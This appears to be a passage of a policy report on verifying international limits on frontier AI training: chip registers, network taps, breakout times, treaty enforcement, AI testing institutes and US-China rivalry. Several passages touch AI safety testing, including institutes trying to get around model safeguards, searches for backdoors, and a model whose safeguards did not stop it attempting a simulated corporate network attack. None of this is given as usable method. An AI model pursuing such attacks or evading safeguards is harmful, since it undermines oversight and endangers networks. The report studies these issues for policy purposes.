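Baker and colleagues arrange the methods in six layers: chip functions, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Any one layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself, and the layers should make up for one another's failures. For example, if each layer had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it about 1.6% of the time.

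The layers are unlikely to be that independent. Chip functions, taps and sensors work only on hardware that carries them, so a state with a secret stock of older chips could avoid all three. That would leave only the three layers that rely on people, and the chance of escaping detection would rise to 12.5%. Confidence about hidden sites therefore depends mostly on spies, defectors and the completeness of the register, however good the equipment at known sites is.

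*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, uses broader groups. It presents oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic checks under proof, and controls on chips and networks under infrastructure. The division is helpful in negotiations because a government must trust people under the first approach, mathematics under the second and equipment under the third. Shih and colleagues want the two countries to consider how to develop the tools in a way both can trust, which matters because neither is likely to accept a device that the other designed alone.

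### Breakout time and the cost of training

Breakout time depends mainly on how many chips a state has when it stops complying. Large training runs use perhaps 40% of their chips' top speed. For 100,000 H100s and a run of 10²⁶ operations, the time needed is:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Its last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily outsiders could find a site of that size.

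| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Ease of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years | Very hard |
| 1,000 | 29 days | About 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | About 10 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

The times cover only the final training run, so a state that also had to run experiments and gather data would take longer, unless it had done so while it was still complying. The times could also be shorter if the chips used less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. Scher and colleagues assume this and calculate that 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in two years.

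A cap of 10²⁶ would be much easier to verify than MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. A state would need a very conspicuous site to break the higher cap within a month, while it could break MIRI's with a site that intelligence agencies might never find. But the higher cap would also permit more capable models, and nobody can say with confidence that those would be safe.

Better training methods make any fixed cap weaker over time. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a model that now takes C operations to train will take C/gᵗ after t years. Scher and colleagues put g at about 3, based on a 2024 study by Ho and others of language models from 2012 to 2023. That study found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to g between about 5.3 and 1.8.

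If g is 3, the number of chips needed to match today's 10²⁴-operation model with a month of training falls from 1,000 to about 333 after one year, 111 after two and 37 after three. It reaches 16, the number that the MIRI draft lets anyone own without monitoring, in a little under four years. Over the study's range of rates, this would take between two and a half and seven years. The study's data predate any serious automation of AI research, so the current rate may well be higher. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7 by itself.

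The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose models. This ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research. Without an effective ban, a cap on computation would give the world some extra years but could not work indefinitely.

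The draft also focuses on training, because Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. That judgement looks less secure now. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. A rule against using a new model for AI research, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, restricts how people use a finished model. To enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from other uses of the model on the same chips, which is much harder than detecting a training run.

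### What happens when a state cheats

If one party to the MIRI draft suspected another of a forbidden training run, they would go through these steps:

1. The suspicious state raises its concern. The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.
2. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, may order a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
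3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, a party may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware. The other parties promise not to treat this as aggression.

The first two steps could take six days even if the Council decided immediately. In that time, 10,000 H100s could finish two runs at the 10²⁴ limit. The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but they suit a cap of 10²⁶ much better.

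The Council's consensus rule is a more serious problem. The United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites, a flaw shared by the Biological Weapons Convention's complaints procedure. The other side would then have to give in or go straight to sanctions and force. Threats of force might deter a small country, but a nuclear power would hardly accept an air strike on its data centres as legitimate enforcement, whatever it had signed. It would be safer to let inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but this requires a council with more than two members.

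### What would still work without inspectors

If a host state expelled inspectors, other states would soon lose the cameras, network taps, interviews and re-run samples. They would still have satellites, spies and the last chip register, so they would know roughly how many chips the host had and where it had kept them, but very little about what the chips were computing.

Even the register would go out of date when chips were moved. A thousand H100s fit into about 125 servers, which one or two trucks could carry, much as Iran could move its enriched uranium. The chips would still need a site with enough electricity and cooling, so a state could hide a thousand far more easily than 100,000.

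AI compares badly with nuclear weapons on warning time, one of the criteria that past inspection regimes suggest. North Korea took years to test a bomb after expelling inspectors, whereas a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply and could lock the inspectors out.

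Physical restrictions could give the others more time. If inspectors had replaced the fast cables between groups of chips with slow ones, the host would have to rewire the data centre before it could start a large run. States could also keep surplus chips switched off under seal, or put large data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Scher and colleagues also mention "mutual killswitches" with which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's chips. If this worked, it would solve the problem of warning time, but each government would have to give its rival the power to turn off part of its economy. In a crisis, each might also fear that the other would act first, or that hackers would find the switch.

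### Who controls the functions inside chips

China has already objected to functions of this kind. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and referred to calls by American politicians for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

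The proposal that worried Beijing is now close to becoming law. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require verifying where advanced chips are through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The US semiconductor industry's association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

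The act is one of three chip bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that spying allegations involving Nvidia would probably help such measures. In early December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the bills his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval they needed to be added to the defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

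China's suspicion would be reasonable even if the H20 contained nothing unusual. Tracking could show an enemy which sites to target, and a remote shut-off would let a company that must obey US law disable Chinese services. The buyer also cannot easily rule out that a later software update will add such a function. Above all, the United States wants tracking to enforce export controls aimed at China, whereas an arms control treaty would bind both countries. If Washington imposes tracking to enforce export controls, it will be harder to persuade Beijing to accept the same technology under a treaty.

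The dispute over chip exports has already affected diplomacy between the US and China. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, describes how a September 2026 report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker added to the uncertainty over planned talks on AI. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group writes that Washington must choose between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. Whichever course Washington takes, chips will remain part of a wider commercial dispute, and verification should be kept separate from it.

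Functions built into American chips would also cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. One of the three bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would push Chinese companies further toward domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Washington would presumably distrust logs from Huawei chips as much as Beijing distrusts logs from Nvidia chips.

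Devices outside the chip look more promising for an agreement between these two countries. Engineers from both sides could examine the design of a network tap or power meter, build it together, and attach it to chips from any maker. Baker and colleagues note that some versions would work on existing chips, although the strongest need new hardware around the chip. They also advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A simpler option would be to leave the power to shut chips down out of a first agreement, since inspectors can verify a cap without it.

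### Can the methods be ready in time?

The optimistic case rests partly on how much states could verify without new technology. They could count chips, install cameras and interview staff as soon as they agreed to do so, and limits on network traffic need only minor changes to existing equipment. Harack and colleagues forecast that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable within about five years, even assuming that efficiency improves rapidly and training is easy to spread across many sites. If efficiency improves more slowly or training is harder to spread, verification should be easier.

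Developers are also building prototypes. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo makes such tools, so it has an interest in sounding confident, but the team's willingness to publish failures is a good sign. The US and China also now have an AI dialogue, which IFP recommends that Washington use to prepare verification measures.

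The pessimistic case is that progress has been slow while the problem has grown. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that developers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in less than two years. Two years later, the pilots that Amodo describes cover racks, whereas a treaty would have to cover sites with 100,000 chips and owners with the resources of a state. Limited funding may explain some of the delay. But a year after the estimate of two to five years for chip functions appeared, Scher and colleagues left it unchanged because they had seen no significant progress. Brundage (2026) points out that even when no hostile government is involved, outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

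Both cases can be right, because they apply to different limits. A cap of around 10²⁶ operations could rely at first on chip counts, cameras, slower networks and interviews at fairly few large sites. Two governments frightened enough to admit inspectors could probably set this up in a year or two. A cap of 10²⁴ would require them to find sites with as few as a thousand chips and to measure the work at large sites with an error well below 1%, and no existing method does either reliably.

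Waiting for less intrusive technology has a drawback, because training a given model will take less computing power in the meantime. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations when a five-year research programme begins will take about 4 × 10²³ when it ends. The new tools would then have to enforce a limit about 240 times lower to keep out the same model. Governments that want a limit would therefore do better to begin with intrusive inspections of the largest sites and replace them with less revealing methods as these become reliable.

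## Networks of AI testing institutes under political strain

AI testing institutes try to find out what a model can do. A register of chips can't show this, though it can help show that a large training run took place. The institutes' staff give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. They also try to get around its safeguards. Some of their work is on testing methods, because two teams that test the same model in slightly different ways can get different results.

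### The network and its joint tests

Ten institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement (2024) describes them as technical organisations. By October 2026 the network had published three joint tests.

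| Joint test | Who took part | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | The United States, Britain and Singapore led; the report does not name the others | Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Much better answers in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | All ten, but the United States only commented on the cybersecurity part | In the language part, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English |
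| AI agents, July 2025 | Nine, without the United States | Two unnamed models on fraud and data leaks in nine languages; two more on cybersecurity | Average pass rates of 46% and 23% on fraud and leaks |

The low pass rates in the third test partly reflect incompetence. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless task, or in some cases by being unable to use the tools. Each model did 156 tasks per language, once each, so a pass rate of 46% in one language has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Small differences between languages could therefore be due to chance.

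The more useful findings were about testing methods. Institutes often use one AI model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. In the third test, the AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grader, and were usually more lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on them could easily declare a model safe for Kiswahili speakers when it wasn't.

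A few members do most of the technical work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviewed the published record of each institute's role and found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, so money does not fully explain the pattern. The reports may leave out some of what the other members did, and Canada may have preferred to specialise. But a member that has only translated and graded may not be able to repeat a test if the leaders lose interest.

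### What changed after the US government did

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". By October 2026 the US body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes how the term spread to emails, speeches and official titles.

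The network dropped "safety" from its name too. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States hosted that meeting. Its standards agency, NIST, which houses the US centre, gives the American reasons for taking part in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026): to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

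All ten members were still in the network when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network had just completed its first guidance document, which covers how independent evaluators can choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The guidance is useful, and every member could agree to it. But Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025, so the network seems to have moved from joint testing to writing guidance.

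Membership numbers therefore overstate how much countries cooperate in the network. The United States co-led the first joint test, commented on part of the second and missed the third, but remained a member. Its testing centre has also become weaker at home. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and was recently asked to answer informally to a White House office. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings.

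The centre's official mandate also limits the role the network can play. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" as one of the centre's tasks. The US government can support a common testing method, but it would probably resist a common score above which other countries restrict an American model.

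### China's separate institutions

China does not belong to the network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, launched its own evaluation initiative at a UN agency's summit in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that the academy asked organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks.

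The American centre deals with Chinese models mostly as objects of study. Its mandate includes looking for backdoors and foreign influence in "adversary" systems, and it has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre did not need Z.ai's permission because anyone can download the model. Chinese institutes cannot download the leading American models, whose owners keep the weights private.

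Having two separate networks may matter little while their members only write guidance. But if governments in different networks disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, each could cite its own institute's results and reject the other's.

### Two networks that outlived political failure

The first comparison is with the monitoring system of the nuclear test ban treaty, which still operates although the treaty has never entered into force. Just over 300 of the system's 337 planned facilities are running. The plan includes 16 laboratories and 321 monitoring stations, of which 170 are designed to detect shock waves in the ground, 60 low-frequency sound in the air, and 11 sound in the oceans. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also test for radioactive gases.

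Twenty-two seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, even though its yield was under a kilotonne and the monitoring system was far from complete. More than 100 stations detected the last and largest test, in September 2017. Seismic data can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. Stronger evidence came from radioactive xenon, which a station in Canada detected about two weeks after the 2006 test, and stations in Japan and Russia detected about two months after the February 2013 test.

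States have kept the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty running through serious disputes. The United States has never ratified the treaty but pays more than a fifth of the budget. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but said its stations would keep sending data.

The treaty organisation in Vienna sends its data to governments, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. The organisation replied that its system had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and that it could not determine their cause from the data. An on-site inspection might have settled whether there had been a nuclear explosion, but the organisation cannot send inspectors until the treaty is in force.

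WHO's influenza network dates from 1952. Laboratories in about 130 countries test patients' samples and send some of the viruses to a few specialised centres, including one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Experts from these centres meet twice a year to recommend which strains the next vaccines should contain.

In January 2025 the US government told CDC staff to stop working with WHO. CDC experts still joined the vaccine meeting by video a month later, and in March US regulators chose the strains recommended at the meeting. It is less clear how fully American laboratories have taken part since US membership ended in January 2026. The United States still needs the data, because new strains usually appear in other countries first.

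Countries' need for the data did not prevent every breakdown in cooperation. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Countries did not agree until 2011 on a framework under which manufacturers pay about half of the network's running costs and promise WHO a share of their pandemic vaccines.

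### Why technical networks last

Both networks give members data they could not easily collect alone, cost little by government standards, and attach no automatic penalty to a finding. A government can therefore stay in without committing to act on an unwelcome finding. The same features keep the networks weak, since no one has to act on a seismic record or a virus sample.

Two surviving networks are weak evidence, because networks that collapsed attract less attention. The Open Skies Treaty is a useful comparison. It let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and share the pictures, at modest cost and with no automatic penalties. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights, but it also had less to lose by leaving because its satellites already took better pictures. Its allies, which had fewer satellites,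 wanted the treaty to continue. The treaty's low cost and lack of penalties did not keep a member that had little need for the data.

| | Nuclear-test monitoring | Influenza network | AI testing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members gain | Explosion data, which also help with tsunami warnings | Early knowledge of new strains | Shared methods and tests in more languages |
| Cost a year | About $130 million | About $56 million, in a 2010 estimate | No published total; $10 million for the US centre and roughly $80 million for the British one |
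| Who can withhold the evidence | A host can switch off its stations, but others will still detect a large explosion | A country can keep its samples | A company can refuse access to an unreleased model |
| Who acts on a finding | Governments | Governments and vaccine makers | Governments and AI companies |

The AI network clearly meets two of the three conditions. Its joint tests are cheap and have not embarrassed anyone. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names the two models in the language test but does not reveal which results belong to which model. The report on the third test doesn't name the models.

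The weak point is that the United States has limited need of the other members. Most of the leading closed models are American, so the US centre can approach their developers directly, much as the US government could rely on its own satellites. But it can't easily learn at home how models fail in Kiswahili or Farsi, or how criminals use them abroad. American companies also have an interest in the network, because one accepted method would save them from ten different national tests. These are real reasons to stay, but weaker than the need for other countries' flu samples.

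### Access that depends on companies

A testing institute usually needs a company's consent to examine a model before release, when a bad result would be most useful. An earthquake sensor, by contrast, can detect an explosion without permission from whoever set it off. The joint tests mostly avoided the need for consent by using models that anyone can download. These are rarely the most capable models available, and by the time an institute can download one, it is too late to prevent its release.

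The US centre relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, and made the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026) records three more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers may hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. This matters because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to produce the answer. But these agreements are with the US centre and do not give Kenya or Japan any access.

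US testing may also be moving outside the network. The executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the government's early access to frontier models and gave NIST only a consultative role. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. If the important tests are run under secret rules, the US centre will have less to share with its foreign partners, even if relations with them are good.

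Making access compulsory would remove the companies' veto. The EU has partly done this through its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. An institute with such powers could attach consequences to its findings without worrying that companies would stop cooperating. But it would also be a regulator, and the United States wants its own centre to guard against regulators abroad. The network is therefore more likely to last if it leaves enforcement to its members' own laws. It could still make those laws work better, for example by giving a court in one country confidence in a test run by another country's institute.

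### What rivals can safely share

The network's members are mostly allies. Sharing safety research with a rival is riskier, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in software that both sides use.

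According to that analysis, the safest subjects for joint work are verification methods and shared protocols. American and Soviet scientists set a good precedent for work on verification in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The measurements helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on testing. Joint work on verification devices helps a side that wants to cheat look for flaws, but the other side's engineers would also be looking for them.

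Some safety devices are also simple enough to explain without revealing much else. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that this was possible because the early locks revealed nothing sensitive about the weapons.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A good set of questions about making a pathogen more infectious is partly a guide to doing it, and attackers could use a list of successful ways around a model's safeguards. Canada's institute recommends withholding such material even from otherwise transparent reports. Publishing the questions would also make the test unreliable, since a developer could train a model on the answers.

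In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests judging a technique by how much it improves a model's safety compared with its capabilities. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can reliably measure those percentages in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models safer but also much more useful.

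| Kind of research | What a rival could gain | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
| How to run, repeat and log a test | Very little | Share openly |
| Verification devices | Some knowledge of their flaws | Develop jointly |
| Training methods that make models safer | Possibly a better product | Decide case by case |
| Questions about weapons or hacking; ways around safeguards | Practical help with an attack | Share only that the test exists, and perhaps the broad result |

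Which tests are safe to share will change as models improve. A hacking test that is too easy for today's best models may reveal little worth protecting, but a new one could contain a weakness that nobody has fixed. American and Chinese institutes could start by separately running the same published test on an openly downloadable model and comparing their results. This would require no company's consent and reveal no secrets, and the institutes could use any disagreement to find which parts of the method to fix before they had to argue about a model that worried one of them.

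## Whether AI is easier or harder to agree on than health, arms or climate

Better tests and monitoring would let governments check compliance with a limit on AI, but governments still have to want one. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that they may not want one soon enough, because the leading powers have little to gain from an agreement before advanced AI arrives, governments disagree about how much AI matters, and diplomacy is too slow to keep up. Leicht expects narrow deals made in a hurry after something has gone wrong. More hopeful writers point out that few states and companies can build the most capable models, and that those models may endanger whoever builds them.

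### How many parties have to agree

Frontier AI depends on far fewer actors than pandemic control or climate policy. An outbreak can start in any country, and the ten largest emitters of greenhouse gases, counting the EU as one, produce only about two-thirds of the world total. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. (The UN panel's shares of 75% and 15% cover only the 500 largest supercomputers.) Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

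Having few parties makes talks simpler but also makes each party indispensable, so states could not go ahead without the United States as they did with the Pandemic Agreement. Leicht also doubts that a smaller power could bring the United States and China together, because smaller powers have no frontier models to give up, usually know less about AI than those two do, and might appear to be trying to catch up.

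If Chinese developers were years behind, American restraint alone might be enough for a while. Estimates of their lag vary widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and never by less than four. The US testing centre, then called CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in spring 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost closed, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%.

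Some of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145, a difference of less than 6%. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored slightly higher than Qwen3-Max in April of that year, so a gap of a few percent can represent many months.

The gap between US and Chinese models also depends on the task. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the leading US models in tests of front-end web programming. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the same model did much worse at hacking. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate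 network, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

A lead of seven or eight months is probably too short for the United States to hold back for long unless China does too. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that the current gap matters less than the gap there would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers get some of their models' abilities from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too, though perhaps by less. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

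Open-weight models, which anyone can download, complicate agreement on AI. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by four months on average. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release with open weights, completed an entire simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Only four closed models had completed the attack before, though the best of them succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

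An agreement on training or releasing such models would still need only the few companies that can train them to take part. Rules on how people use the models would need nearly every state to take part, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. China would also be harder to persuade to limit releases. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes cheap, open models as China's route to worldwide adoption. The United States may be moving the same way, since Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that it needed more open models to compete.

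### Who controls the supply of chips

Dozens of countries have uranium ore, but nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that the chips need. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips by regulating a small number of factories.

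China is trying to replace these suppliers, with limited success so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Nvidia would produce.

Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times that amount of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. If these estimates are right, today's suppliers will remain hard to avoid for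 at least four more years.

However, smuggled chips still reach China despite the existing controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In 2024 and 2025 Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's estimate excludes foreign data centres rented by Chinese customers, and US rules generally allowed such rentals when the estimate was made.

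A more fundamental difficulty is that the key suppliers are in the United States or in countries that depend on it for security. A treaty enforced through them would give one party leverage over the other. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to find any AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

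The chip shortage could also give Washington something to trade. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and therefore argues for keeping export controls. But for the same reason, access to chips would probably be a valuable reward for accepting limits, if inspectors could track the chips after delivery.

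### What states would give up

The major powers gave up chemical weapons when they no longer expected to gain much from them, and companies had substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. AI could bring both income and military strength, and no substitute exists for a more capable model. In these respects AI looks more like fossil fuels, which governments have found very hard to limit.

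An AI agreement could be easier to reach than a climate agreement because it need not take away anything that people already have. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave existing models in use, whereas a climate agreement threatens power stations and cars that people already own. Governments can often accept the loss of a future benefit more easily than the closure of an existing industry. But investors have already paid for data centres in the expectation of better models, so a halt to development could cause large losses even if every current product stayed on sale.

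Another reply, based on nuclear arms control, is that the value of an additional weapon matters more than the value of the whole arsenal. Once two countries can destroy each other, a few hundred more warheads add little, and both can save money by stopping. It's unclear whether AI will reach a similar point. So far each new generation of models has been worth having, and one that could speed up AI research might be worth more than all its predecessors. The reply would be stronger if governments came to believe that the next generation might be uncontrollable, because such a model could do its owner more harm than good.

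A halt would also cost American companies more revenue today than Chinese ones. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. China, however, might give up more of what it hopes to earn later.

### Treaties and model releases run at different speeds

Major treaties have usually taken years to go from the first talks to legal force.

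| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | About 10 years |
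| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | About 5 years |
| Pandemic Agreement | February 2022 | May 2025 | Not yet | Almost 5 years so far |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by the following July. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the large AI companies. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would grow about eightfold during a negotiation as quick as New START's and roughly 350-fold during one as slow as the Paris Agreement's. Better training methods would improve models further.

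Treaty-making can go faster than the table suggests. The final round of talks on the partial test ban took less than two weeks in July 1963, because the three governments had already worked through the technical questions and given up on banning underground tests. States can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s.

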